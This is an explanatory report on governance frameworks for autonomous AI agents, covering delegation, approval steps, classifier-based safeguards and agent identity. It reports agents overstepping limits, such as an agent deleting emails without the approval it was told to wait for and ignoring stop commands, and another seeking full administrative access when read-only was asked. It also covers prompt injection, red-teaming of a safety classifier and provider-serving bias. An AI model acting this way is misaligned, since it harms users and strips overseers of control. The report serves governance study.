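# How to design governance frameworks that keep autonomous AI agents serving people

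## What AI agents are and how their autonomy can fail people

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions with tools, not only by producing text. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) contrasts a chatbot, which can write a travel itinerary, with an agent, which can also book the trip and make sure that it does not clash with other appointments. The governance of AI agents consists of the technical controls, company rules and laws that people use to decide what an agent may do, find out what it did and determine who is responsible for the consequences.

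There is no generally agreed definition of an AI agent. Singapore's government acknowledged this in its January 2026 governance framework for agents, the only formal one that Raji and Bashir could find. It listed agents' common features as "some degree of independent planning and action taking" over several steps, toward a goal that the user defines.

Agents are more alike in how they are built. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes a language model with three additions: planning methods that break a large task into smaller ones, a memory outside the model, and connections to other software that let the model search the web or pay a bill. Those connections change what has to be governed. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish a model's output from an agent's decision and its action, and argue that controlling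 who may see which data is no longer enough when a system can also act on them. Unlike a wrong sentence, which a reader can ignore, a wrong payment has to be reversed, and the payee may refuse.

### The people around an agent

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and its user is whoever gives it instructions. These are normally the same person when the agent is a personal assistant, which acts for an individual in that person's own accounts and purchases. At work they often differ. When an employee tells the company's agent to order paper, the employee is the user and the company is the principal.

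The developer is the company that trains the model the agent runs on, and the deployer is the company that puts the agent to work or offers it to users. One company may do both, and "provider" refers to either. Delegation means giving an agent authority to act, whether that authority comes from a principal or another agent. The scope of a delegation is the actions, amounts, data and times it covers.

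Suppose a user gives a personal assistant access to an email account, a calendar and a payment card, and asks it to book a hotel for a work trip for no more than $600. The price limit is plainly part of the scope, but much else is unclear, such as whether the assistant may read every email to learn about the trip or accept a nonrefundable rate.

### What agents do at the end of 2026

OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025. It typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser to order groceries or reserve a table. According to figures from the accounting firm KPMG, cited by Raji and Bashir, about 11% of organisations had deployed agents in the first quarter of that year and 42% in the third.

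Agents later gained the ability to make payments. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), dated November 13, describes a service that lets agents pay by card without access to the card details. Every purchase requires the user's approval and a security check. The service is initially open only to US Pro subscribers, although 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026), OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within spending limits, categories or time periods. The request for a hotel at $600 is an example of this kind of delegation.

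Few shoppers delegate this way yet. More than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose what to buy, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150 (roughly 0.016%), according to *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026). *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Ndidi Oteh, who runs the consultancy Accenture's marketing business, put the share at under 1% of US purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday. She thought it could reach 10% in 2027, at least a tenfold rise in one year.

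Shoppers have some reason to be cautious about AI agents. In *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, Wahba (2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 the card network Visa told 22 personal agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Each agent made 15 shopping trips, and only 57% of the trips led to a purchase that met the shopper's needs or a suitable suggestion. According to survey figures in the same article, 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, and 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them. Governments and companies therefore still have time to write rules for consumer purchases before most people let agents buy things for them, but they have less time to write rules for agents used inside companies.

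### The principal-agent problem

People had trouble delegating tasks to one another long before they could delegate to software. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) defined an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and gives the agent some authority to make decisions. They reasoned that if each side pursues its own advantage, the agent will not always act in the principal's best interests. Their main case was the manager who runs a company with other people's money.

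Unequal knowledge makes the divergence hard to correct. One problem is hidden information, as when a job applicant knows more about their own competence than the employer does, so the employer may hire the wrong person. Another is hidden action, which arises after hiring. The employer cannot see how much care the employee takes, and the results may not reveal it because luck also affects them.

Incomplete instructions would cause difficulty even between people who trusted each other. Nobody can foresee every contingency, and anyone who tried to list them all would save little by delegating. The user who said "$600" did not say whether that included tax or whether a room an hour from the meeting would do, so whoever books the hotel has to decide.

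Jensen and Meckling expressed the price of the arrangement as a sum:

agency costs = monitoring costs + bonding costs + residual loss

Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to observe and restrain the agent. Jensen and Meckling counted budget restrictions and operating rules as monitoring, so the $600 cap qualifies even if nobody watches the booking. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee good conduct or to promise compensation. An assistant has no money to pledge, but its provider could promise to refund any charge above the user's limit. Residual loss is the harm that remains because the agent's decisions still differ from those that would serve the principal best.

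They added that it is generally impossible to bring the sum to zero. Suppose that one booking in ten goes wrong and costs the user $300. With no checks, the expected loss is $30 a booking. If the user glances at each choice before payment, spending $3 worth of time, and catches four errors in five, the total falls to $9, made up of the $3 and a remaining expected loss of $6. Repeating the whole search by hand might catch every error, but it would be worse overall if it took $25 worth of time. The user does best to glance at each choice and accept a few bad bookings. The same arithmetic would justify far heavier checks on a surgical robot or an agent that runs a company's payroll.

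Kolt, a legal scholar, gives the fullest statement of the problem for AI, combining the economics with the common law of agency, the body of rules for people who act on behalf of others. Users know little about an agent's abilities before they rely on it, and may be unable to judge its work afterwards. They also give it vague authority. In an example Kolt takes from the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months. The user doesn't specify which platform to use or what to sell, and sets no limits on how to find customers. A human agent would have to interpret the request reasonably and sometimes go back to ask. Kolt proposes training AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals so that they ask too, though each question takes up some of the time that delegation was meant to save.

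Kolt also examines loyalty and further delegation. A human agent may normally appoint a subagent only if the principal appears to consent, or in an emergency when the two cannot communicate. AutoGPT, an agent that independent programmers released in 2023, could already create subagents, and it is unclear whether those subagents should report to the agent that created them or to the human principal.

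### Where the analogy with human agents breaks

Jensen and Meckling assumed two parties who each pursue their own interests, an assumption that does not fit software well. In early 2025, Kolt found only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue anything like self-interest, and a bonus or a share of the profits gives a program no reason to work harder. Many agents' failures are also failures of competence, in which the agent meets a situation its training did not prepare it for. Better incentives would not have led the agents in Visa's test to ask whether a television was suitable for games.

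Punishment fails for similar reasons. Human agents can be dismissed by a principal, fined by a court or shunned by colleagues. A program has no assets, reputation or fear of prison. Engineers could in principle build in a concern for money, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that an agent with its own resources to protect would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. A program that valued its own freedom would be worse, because it would have a reason to resist being shut down.

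The remaining remedy is to monitor the agent, which is difficult because agents act quickly and at scale. An agent can complete a series of transactions before a person has read the record of the first. Other AI systems can do some of the monitoring, but Kolt points out that they share the agents' weaknesses, and that people who trust the monitors will rely on agents more heavily, so a failure does more damage.

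Some of these problems also arise with corporations. Nobody can imprison a corporation either, as the legal scholar Lawrence Solum observed, but governments can still regulate corporations because their directors and shareholders have something to lose. The developers, deployers and users of AI agents also have something to lose, and rules for agents have to reach them. Software is also easier to examine than human staff, because it can keep a detailed record of everything it does and researchers can run experiments on it that they could never run on an employee. However, the reasoning that a model writes out may not match the process that produced its choice.

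Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), the standard summary of American agency law, a computer program is likewise an instrument of the people who use it and cannot be an agent in the legal sense. The Restatement qualifies this rule with the words "at present", and some scholars dispute it. While the rule holds, any legal duty to the hotel assistant's user must fall on a person or a company, not on the assistant itself. Kolt therefore uses the concepts of agency law to analyse AI agents without claiming that courts would apply that law to them.

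### Four ways in which autonomy fails people

An agent may depart from its instructions. In one version of the hotel case, the assistant books a room at $900. Perhaps it mistook a nightly rate for the full price, or gave more weight to a calendar entry that made a nearby hotel seem essential. It may also have read a prompt injection, which is text in a page, message or file that an agent mistakes for an instruction. The mistake need not have benefited anyone. An agent can do similar harm by following a request too literally. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a system will often push whatever its designer forgot to mention to an extreme value. An assistant told only to find the lowest price might choose a hotel two hours from the meeting.

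In another version, the assistant stays under the limit but books a $590 hotel that pays its provider a commission, passing over a better one at $520. It has served its provider against its user, but the confirmation looks correct, so the user sees no reason to complain. Kolt observes that profit-making companies build the most capable agents and that users may not know about the conflict of interest. The same conflict arises with personal data if the provider uses what the assistant learned from the user's email for advertising. Kolt argues mainly from the companies' incentives and does not measure how often their agents favour them. That rate would be hard to establish from single transactions, because each can look reasonable.

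An agent can also serve its user at the expense of third parties. The assistant might reserve rooms at six hotels to hold their prices, then cancel five on the last permitted evening. This would please the user but leave the hotels with the loss. Kolt gives larger examples, such as an agent that runs an online shop and discriminates unfairly between customers, or rival sellers' agents that learn to collude on prices.

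Kolt concludes that developers should not aim for agents with "single-minded loyalty" to their users, and should have them promote a wider set of interests. It is hard to say whose interests should count and how much. Kolt leaves this open and concedes that a popular system could never obtain the consent of everyone concerned. Few people, moreover, would give a credit card to an assistant that might trade their interests against a stranger's. Human professions offer a narrower standard. A lawyer or a broker works for the client, but only within the law, and need not weigh the welfare of society in every transaction. Holding agents to this standard would rule out collusion, but it might still allow the six reservations.

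Finally, an agent may act with no person directing it. The user of the hotel assistant might close the account after the trip, while a subagent that the assistant created to watch for lower prices keeps making and cancelling reservations. Kolt quotes the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who compared such agents to space junk, forgotten satellites that may collide with working ones or set off a chain of collisions. Zittrain was warning about what may happen, not reporting actual cases.

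Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes an agent's principal from its owner. The principal gives the agent a mandate, which is the authority to act on the principal's behalf, and can revoke it. The owner keeps the agent running and can shut it down. They may be different parties, as when a vendor operates an agent for a customer. Revoking the mandate ends the agent's right to act but doesn't stop the program. An agent with no mandate has no principal, only an owner. Ferreira would hold that owner responsible and require every agent to have an identifiable owner who can effectively stop it. The proposal is theoretical, and it depends on whether a hotel that receives the hundredth reservation can find out who the owner is.

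### The tools of governance

The $600 limit shows why a framework needs several tools. If the payment system enforces it, the limit stops the $900 booking, but it doesn't address the commission, because a $590 booking is within the rules. One receipt is enough to prove the overcharge, while the bias may show only across many bookings. How much an agent may do alone affects all four failures, since a person who approves each step has a chance to catch any of them.

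| Tool | Use in the hotel case | Main failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | The payment system blocks any charge above $600. | The agent departs from its instructions. |
| Approval | The assistant stops until the user agrees to the hotel and the price. | The agent departs from its instructions, above all where nobody can undo the result. |
| Records | A log lists the hotels that the assistant compared and the actions that it took. | Any of the four, because investigators need to know what happened. |
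| Audit | An outside examiner compares thousands of bookings with the provider's commissions. | The agent serves its provider against its user. |
| Liability | The person or company responsible pays the hotels for wrongful reservations. | The agent harms third parties. |
| Duties | A duty of loyalty obliges the provider to act in the user's interest and disclose commissions. | The agent serves its provider against its user. |
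| Registration | A public register links the assistant to someone who can stop it. | The agent acts with no person directing it. |

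## Deciding what an agent may do alone and what needs approval

An approval step is a point where an agent must stop until a person agrees. The rules' designers must decide where to put these steps. If there are too few, the hotel assistant can pay for a nonrefundable room in the wrong city before anyone looks. But a user who has to approve too many steps ends up making the booking one click at a time, and probably stops reading what they are approving.

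### Sorting an agent's actions

One workable procedure is to list the actions an agent could take, rate each one, and assign it to one of four classes: act alone, act and report, ask first, or never.

The list of actions an agent can take should start from its tools. Booking a hotel involves several actions: searching, reading the calendar, opening some emails, giving a website the traveller's name and paying. Access to an email account also lets the assistant delete messages or request password resets for other accounts. No trip requires either, but both belong on the list because the designer needs to know what the assistant could do by mistake as well as what it should do.

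The designer then rates each action by how much harm it would do if it were wrong, whether anyone could undo it, and who would suffer. Actions can often be undone only for a limited time. If a room has free cancellation until Thursday evening, "act and report" is safe only if the user learns of the booking before then. Who would suffer matters because a user can accept a risk to their own $600, but can't consent on behalf of a colleague whose home address is in the same mailbox.

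| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Can anyone undo it? | Who suffers | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search hotel sites and compare prices | Wasted time | There is nothing to undo | The user | Act alone |
| Read calendar entries for the travel dates | A small loss of privacy | No, but the data stays in the account | The user and people named in the entries | Act alone |
| Reserve a refundable room under $600 | An unwanted reservation | Yes, until the deadline | The user, and the hotel slightly | Act and report |
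| Pay for a nonrefundable room under $600 | Up to $600 | Rarely | The user | Ask first |
| Email a client to move the meeting | A lost or awkward meeting | No | The user and the client | Ask first |
| Delete emails | Lost records | Only for a while | The user and correspondents | Never |
| Raise its own spending limit | No fixed ceiling | Not once it has spent the money | The user | Never |

Some of these assignments depend on judgement. For example, a consultant who travels every week might let the assistant buy nonrefundable rooms and report afterwards. The last row should not vary, because an agent that can change its own limits is not effectively bound by them.

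Rating actions one at a time can also mislead. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that operations that seem safe individually can combine in harmful ways. Reading an email and filling in a web form are each harmless, but an assistant that does both can paste a private message into a stranger's form. Similarly, ten refundable reservations at $590 each could tie up $5,900 of the user's credit, although each passes the test in the table. The designer therefore needs to limit totals and combinations as well as classify each action.

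### Two public schemes

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the British regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications. Its *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper that the regulators say is not policy, sorts AI services into five levels. A "tool" does only what the user asks in the moment, such as summarising a document. An "assistant" plans a few steps and proposes the next one, but leaves the user to carry it out. An "operator" handles a limited workflow from start to finish once the user authorises it, such as submitting an expense claim. A "collaborator" starts and coordinates work without constant prompting and asks before high-impact decisions. An "autonomous actor" makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help, perhaps with a budget limit and an off switch.

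In the hotel case, software that shortlists three rooms is an assistant. It is an operator if it books one after the user says yes, and a collaborator if it detects a new trip in the calendar and starts arranging a room unasked.

In March 2026 the DRCF placed most practical deployments at the assistant and operator levels and described the two highest levels as largely theoretical. That judgement has dated quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about its programming agent, reports that by August the self-driving company Nuro was running research agents overnight that returned finished code for engineers to review in the morning. People still set the goals and checked the results, but this comes close to the description of a collaborator.

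Approval has to be decided for each action, so an autonomy level that describes a whole product is too broad. An agent that books hotels may be an operator when it reserves refundable rooms but only an assistant when it emails clients. The level also doesn't indicate how much damage a product can do. An agent that files expense claims and one that changes security settings could both be operators.

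Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the January 2026 *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Under its four dimensions, organisations should assess and bound the risks before they deploy an agent, make people meaningfully accountable for it, put technical controls and processes in place, and equip end users to use it responsibly.

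Under the first dimension, IMDA distinguishes an agent's "action-space" (the actions its tools and permissions allow) from its autonomy (how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal). A programming agent that investigates faults as it sees fit, but cannot change any files, has a lot of autonomy and little power to do harm. Another might be able to change any file but need approval for each change. The two would be hard to rank on a single scale, and they need different controls.

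IMDA then assesses risk by impact and likelihood. Impact depends on how well the field tolerates errors, the agent's access to sensitive data and outside systems, whether it can change data or only read it, and how easily its actions can be reversed. Errors become more likely with greater autonomy, more complex tasks and systems, exposure to outside content, and reliance on another company's agent that the deployer cannot fully inspect. IMDA wrote the list for organisations and did not include harm to outsiders as a separate factor, so a designer who uses the list should add it.

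Both schemes cite a 2025 paper by Feng, McDonald and Zhang that names levels after the human user's role, from operator to observer. The operator in that paper is a person in close control, whereas the DRCF's operator is the software. A contract that refers to an "operator-level" agent should therefore specify which scheme it follows.

### A help desk with three tiers

The May update of Singapore's framework includes a case that follows nearly the same procedure as the table above. Dayos, a business automation company based in Singapore, replaced its IT help-desk software with an agent. Before launch, the company scored every type of request by how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

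| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, questions about status | It proposes a solution and the employee who asked confirms it. A reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. |
| 30% | Corrections to links between systems, failed connections | It diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve. |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of software into live use | It does nothing, and people do the work. |

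Dayos reported that the change took 45 days and cut its licensing costs by $121,000 a year. Those figures do not measure how often the agent was wrong.

The first tier also looks less safe than its label, "fully reversible", suggests. An administrator can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but that doesn't undo what someone read in the meantime. An audit every two weeks may come too late. The employee's confirmation doesn't help if an impostor is posing as the employee to ask for their password. Dayos's scoring could have caught this if it had rated what people can do with a permission as well as the permission itself.

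IMDA recommends that agents get approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recommends letting users set their own thresholds, such as a price above which the agent must ask, and having the agent stop when its behaviour is unusual, for instance if it picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. Checking for unusual behaviour can catch mistakes that a fixed table would miss, such as a $580 room that is within the hotel assistant's limit but is probably a mistake in a town where rooms normally cost $90.

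### When asking is worth the trouble

The table leaves a middle group of actions that are harmful enough to worry about and frequent enough to make constant questions a nuisance. A simple sum helps with these. Asking pays when

error rate × share of errors the reviewer catches × loss per error > cost of one review

In an invented example, the assistant chooses the wrong room once in 100 bookings, each mistake costs $300, and an attentive user catches 70% of the mistakes. A check then saves an average of 0.01 × 0.70 × $300 = $2.10. If the check takes 30 seconds and the user's time is worth $20 an hour, it costs about $0.17, so the assistant should ask before booking.

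If a mistake would cost only $5, such as when the assistant orders the wrong breakfast, the check saves $0.035 but costs $0.17. At these rates, the check breaks even when a mistake would cost about $24. Below that amount, the user is better off letting the assistant act and report.

The result depends heavily on the reviewer's attention. If a tired user catches only 5% of mistakes, checking the $300 booking saves $0.15, slightly less than the check costs, and the break-even loss rises to about $333.

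Attention in turn depends on how often the assistant asks. Imagine a trip with 60 small choices worth $5 each and one $300 booking at the end. If the assistant asks about everything, the small questions take 30 seconds each, or $10 worth of the user's time in total, and prevent at most $2.10 of losses. They may also leave the user clicking without reading by the time the booking appears, which would reduce the value of that check from $2.10 to $0.15.

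This calculation counts only the user's losses, so an assistant that reserves six rooms and cancels five at the last minute looks free of errors. It also handles rare disasters badly. A one-in-a-million chance of emptying a $50,000 account adds only five cents to the expected loss, but few people would accept that risk to save a click, and nobody knows the true probability. Attackers also make the error rate unreliable, because prompt injection causes mistakes exactly when someone stands to gain from them.

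The DRCF notes that data protection law requires human supervision when a system processes personal information and its decisions could have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company must meet this duty even if reviews cost more than they save, because the duty protects people's rights. EU law also requires human oversight of some systems.

### How people approve in practice

Most of the evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how users handled those requests. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

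The experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, though the company acknowledges that experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more correction. It also cautions that software is unusually easy to supervise, since a programmer can run the code and see whether it works.

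An agent can also stop to ask for clarification. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which is roughly the behaviour Kolt wanted developers to train. It is useful alongside fixed approval steps but a poor replacement for them, because an agent that is confidently wrong will not ask.

The same study sampled almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% of them, about 8,000, appeared irreversible. An agent that matched this average and asked before every irreversible action would ask a person about once every 125 actions, which looks manageable. The estimate is rough, since Claude itself classified the actions, and nearly half of them came from software engineering. A shopping agent would presumably have a higher share of irreversible actions.

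By August 2026 Anthropic had more direct evidence of inattention. Nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had avoided some permission requests by writing rules that approved commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. Users also accepted 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, but that is weak evidence on its own because most of the commands were probably safe and a careful reviewer would have accepted them too.

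Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

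At a catch rate of 13.6%, the invented $300 check would save $0.41, still more than it costs. At 5%, it would not be worth making. The testers may have been less careful than users working on their own projects, because they had less to lose in a test environment. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline within sessions, since the stakes were the same at the start. Anthropic's engineers call the problem "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the DRCF uses "consent fatigue" to describe users who stop reading requests and agree automatically.

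Fatigue is only part of the explanation. Even someone who is wide awake can be affected by automation bias, which the digital ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes as the tendency to over-trust a system that has performed reliably in the past. In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some participants in a flight simulation an automated aid that occasionally failed to raise an alert. That group missed 41% of the problems, compared with 3% for participants without the aid, according to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog post that gathers such research.

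The post also describes *Habituation at the Gate*, a 2026 study of more than 11,000 reviews of agent-written code. As people used the agents for longer, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. Better code, or better knowledge of where to look, could explain some of that change. The flight simulation is stronger evidence of misplaced trust because the researchers knew which alerts were missing.

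Fatigue and automation bias need different remedies. Asking for approval less often reduces fatigue, but it may have no effect on automation bias or make it worse, since a reviewer who sees one request a week from an agent that has never failed has good reason to expect the next request to be sound.

### Making approval work

Anthropic responded by moving most of the decisions from people to software. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate AI classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

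The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers had reviewed. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while they caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total only to 943. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it published the study to justify making auto mode the default, but the gap is far too wide for a modest bias in the design to explain.

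A classifier can still miss unsafe actions. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic examples, it missed 12% of them. Anthropic strengthened it in response, and the miss rate fell to 7%. A classifier can also achieve a low miss rate by blocking too much, so deployers need to know how often it stops safe actions. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a refusal. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

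People seem to do better at reviewing larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than danger, but they show that users were reading. Before it starts, the hotel assistant could likewise propose a plan to search within a mile of the meeting, prefer refundable rooms and spend up to $600 including tax. Once the user agrees, they need only see the final choice, while a classifier checks the steps in between.

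IMDA advises organisations to keep approval requests short and make the risk clear instead of showing long technical logs. For complex decisions, a person might edit the plan, and for high-risk ones, the organisation might require a written reason. Tencent's programming agent, CodeBuddy, explains difficult commands in plain language and mentions their side effects. Such explanations should accompany the important facts, not replace them, because the agent may have misunderstood the task. The user of the hotel assistant should see the hotel, the full price and the cancellation terms as they appear on the booking page.

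An approval delegates some authority, so it also needs a scope. CodeBuddy can read files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a particular command can last for an entire project. If a later command resembles an approved one but contains something suspicious, the system asks for approval again. This partly protects against a problem with Claude Code's advance approvals, where a rule written to save a few clicks could allow almost any action.

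Finally, someone has to check the reviewers. IMDA suggests tracking how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond. Neither measure is conclusive, because a low refusal rate may mean either that nobody is reading the requests or that the agent makes few bad ones. A deployer could learn more by using the method from Anthropic's experiment and occasionally inserting a harmless fake request that a careful reviewer should refuse. Organisations could then use the share refused to estimate the catch rate in the calculation above instead of guessing it.

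### When the agent forgets to ask

An approval step is also useless if the agent can act without approval. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, described on X how this happened with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works as a personal assistant through chat apps. Yue had told the agent to go through an email inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until Yue agreed. It began deleting messages anyway. Yue sent instructions to stop from a phone, but they had no effect, and Yue had to run to the agent's computer to halt it.

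By Yue's account, the agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox was much larger, so the agent had to condense its record of the conversation to fit the model's limited memory, and the condensed version left out the instruction to wait. This is one user's explanation of one incident, but it identifies two failures. The approval step existed only as a sentence in the agent's memory, and stopping the agent depended on its cooperation.

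In its advice on OpenClaw that May, IMDA addressed the first weakness by telling organisations to enforce approval through the surrounding system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a safeguard that consists only of instructions. It also advised them to test the restrictions before deployment by attempting forbidden actions, and to avoid leaving the agent unsupervised for long periods. More generally, it recommends that the system refuse an action by default when no human reviewer is available. In the hotel case, access controls should enforce "never delete emails" by denying the assistant permission to delete them.

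The incident also shows a limit to Anthropic's point about experienced users who watch and interrupt. Interruption can replace approval only if the person notices the problem in time, the stop control works, and the damage so far is tolerable. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but someone who interrupts a shopping agent just after it has paid is too late to prevent the payment.

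### Whether fully autonomous agents should exist at all

Mitchell and colleagues, of the AI company Hugging Face, argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents under any approval scheme. They distinguish five levels of agent by how much the model controls what a program does. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a programmer has laid out. At the third, it selects tools and their inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code, and they classify this as the only level where the system alone has control.

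Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and research, and grouped them under 14 values, including privacy, efficiency and safety. They then considered how giving agents more control affects each value. More autonomy brings some benefits, particularly in efficiency and assistance, but the risks to privacy, safety and security grow with every level. Below the fifth level, full autonomy, developers determine which code the agent can use and can, for example, block communication with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code could create breaches that its developers did not foresee, or override human control. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, and they favour semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control.

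The argument gives reasons to expect that risk rises with autonomy but does not measure how steeply, and a ban at the fifth level needs a reason to think that the last step is worse than the others. Mitchell and colleagues also define full autonomy in two ways. Their table of levels counts any agent that creates and executes new code as fully autonomous, which would include the programming agents that companies now use every day. Elsewhere, they define full autonomy as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints". Under that definition, an agent confined to a closed test environment and barred from certain actions is not fully autonomous, so the prohibition covers far fewer systems.

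Some researchers favor full autonomy because they hope it would help explain human intelligence or compensate for human error, and others because they consider it part of artificial general intelligence. Mitchell and colleagues reply that if anyone builds such a system, people should still keep some control over it. This answers the second group only if a system can be general without being fully autonomous, which Mitchell and colleagues assume.

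The practical objection to requiring human approval at every step is that it defeats the purpose of an agent and wears out the person approving. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its later data support the point about safety and suggest how much the friction slows work. Among business customers, users of auto mode completed about 25% more code changes, although early adopters may have been more productive to begin with. Anthropic sells these agents and benefits from lighter rules, but the testers' approval of dangerous commands is still a problem for any regulator who would rely on universal approval.

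Mitchell and colleagues call for clear boundaries, reliable means of override and ways to verify that an agent stays within its limits, but not for human approval of every action. An agent could meet these requirements and still take thousands of small steps alone. Their disagreement with optimists is about whether the boundaries will hold once an agent can write its own tools. The actions that auto mode has blocked give some support to each side. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent asked to get read-only access to billing data tried to obtain full administrative control. The classifier stopped it, as optimists would expect, but Mitchell and colleagues would predict its attempt to gain far more power than the task required.

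Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error because they had a second warning system to check and enough time to check it. The user of a hotel assistant has neither a second source nor enough time if the request for approval contains only the assistant's summary and the room may sell out within two minutes. A refundable hold on the room and a link to the hotel's own page would let the user check the details before deciding.

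## Giving agents an identity and limited permissions

The limits and approval steps in the hotel case work only if someone other than the assistant can tell the assistant apart from its user. People often make this impossible by giving an agent their password. The booking site and the bank then can't distinguish the agent's login from the user's. They have no reason to refuse a booking for a $900 room, because the user is allowed to make one, and their records will show that the user did.

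The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) describes letting agents log in as human users as a more pressing threat than any new technical attack. A group within the foundation, a non-profit standards body, wrote it for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The group's members report that private equity firms have let assistants log in to email and document systems as partners of the firm while researching acquisitions. Insurers have agents that decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. If such an agent pays a fraudulent claim, the log shows the adjuster's name, and the adjuster may be unable to prove that the agent did it. A corrupt adjuster could also pay a fraudulent claim and blame the agent.

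These are anecdotes, but NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post based partly on public comments, also describes password sharing as common at home and at work. An agent that runs on a laptop under its user's account causes the same problem without needing a password, because it can open whatever the user can.

Each agent should have its own identity and a credential, a digital token that proves who the agent is and what it may do. The credential should follow the rule of least privilege, which means that it grants only the access the agent's task needs.

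### How a limited delegation works

The user first signs in directly to the service that holds the account, such as a payment provider, so the assistant never sees the password. OpenID Connect is a protocol that lets one service confirm to another who has signed in.

The assistant then identifies itself and its deployer, usually by signing a message with a secret key. The payment provider checks the signature against a public key that the deployer has registered. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, gives running programs identities of this kind. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that SPIFFE verifies the computing infrastructure on which a program runs, not the model inside it. A deployer could therefore replace an agent's model and keep the same identity.

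It is also unclear what should count as one agent. The OpenID Foundation notes that two agents built on the same model can behave very differently if they have different instructions, and there is no standard way to record the difference.

Next, the payment provider shows the user what the assistant wants to do. If the user agrees, the provider issues a credential that identifies the user and the assistant and states what the assistant may do and when the credential expires. OAuth, the usual standard for this step, lets a person give an application limited access to an account without sharing a password. Many people have used it to let one website read their calendar or contacts on another.

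Each time the assistant acts, it presents the credential and the service checks it. A check at the start of the day isn't enough, because the assistant may have read a malicious page since then. If the service cannot complete the check, it should refuse the request. The OpenID Foundation warns against systems that quietly fall back on old keys or manual settings when verification fails.

Finally, the user or the deployer must be able to revoke the credential. If a service checks every request with the issuer, it can reject a revoked credential immediately, but every purchase then depends on the issuer being online. If it checks only the signature and expiry time, it will keep accepting a revoked credential until it expires.

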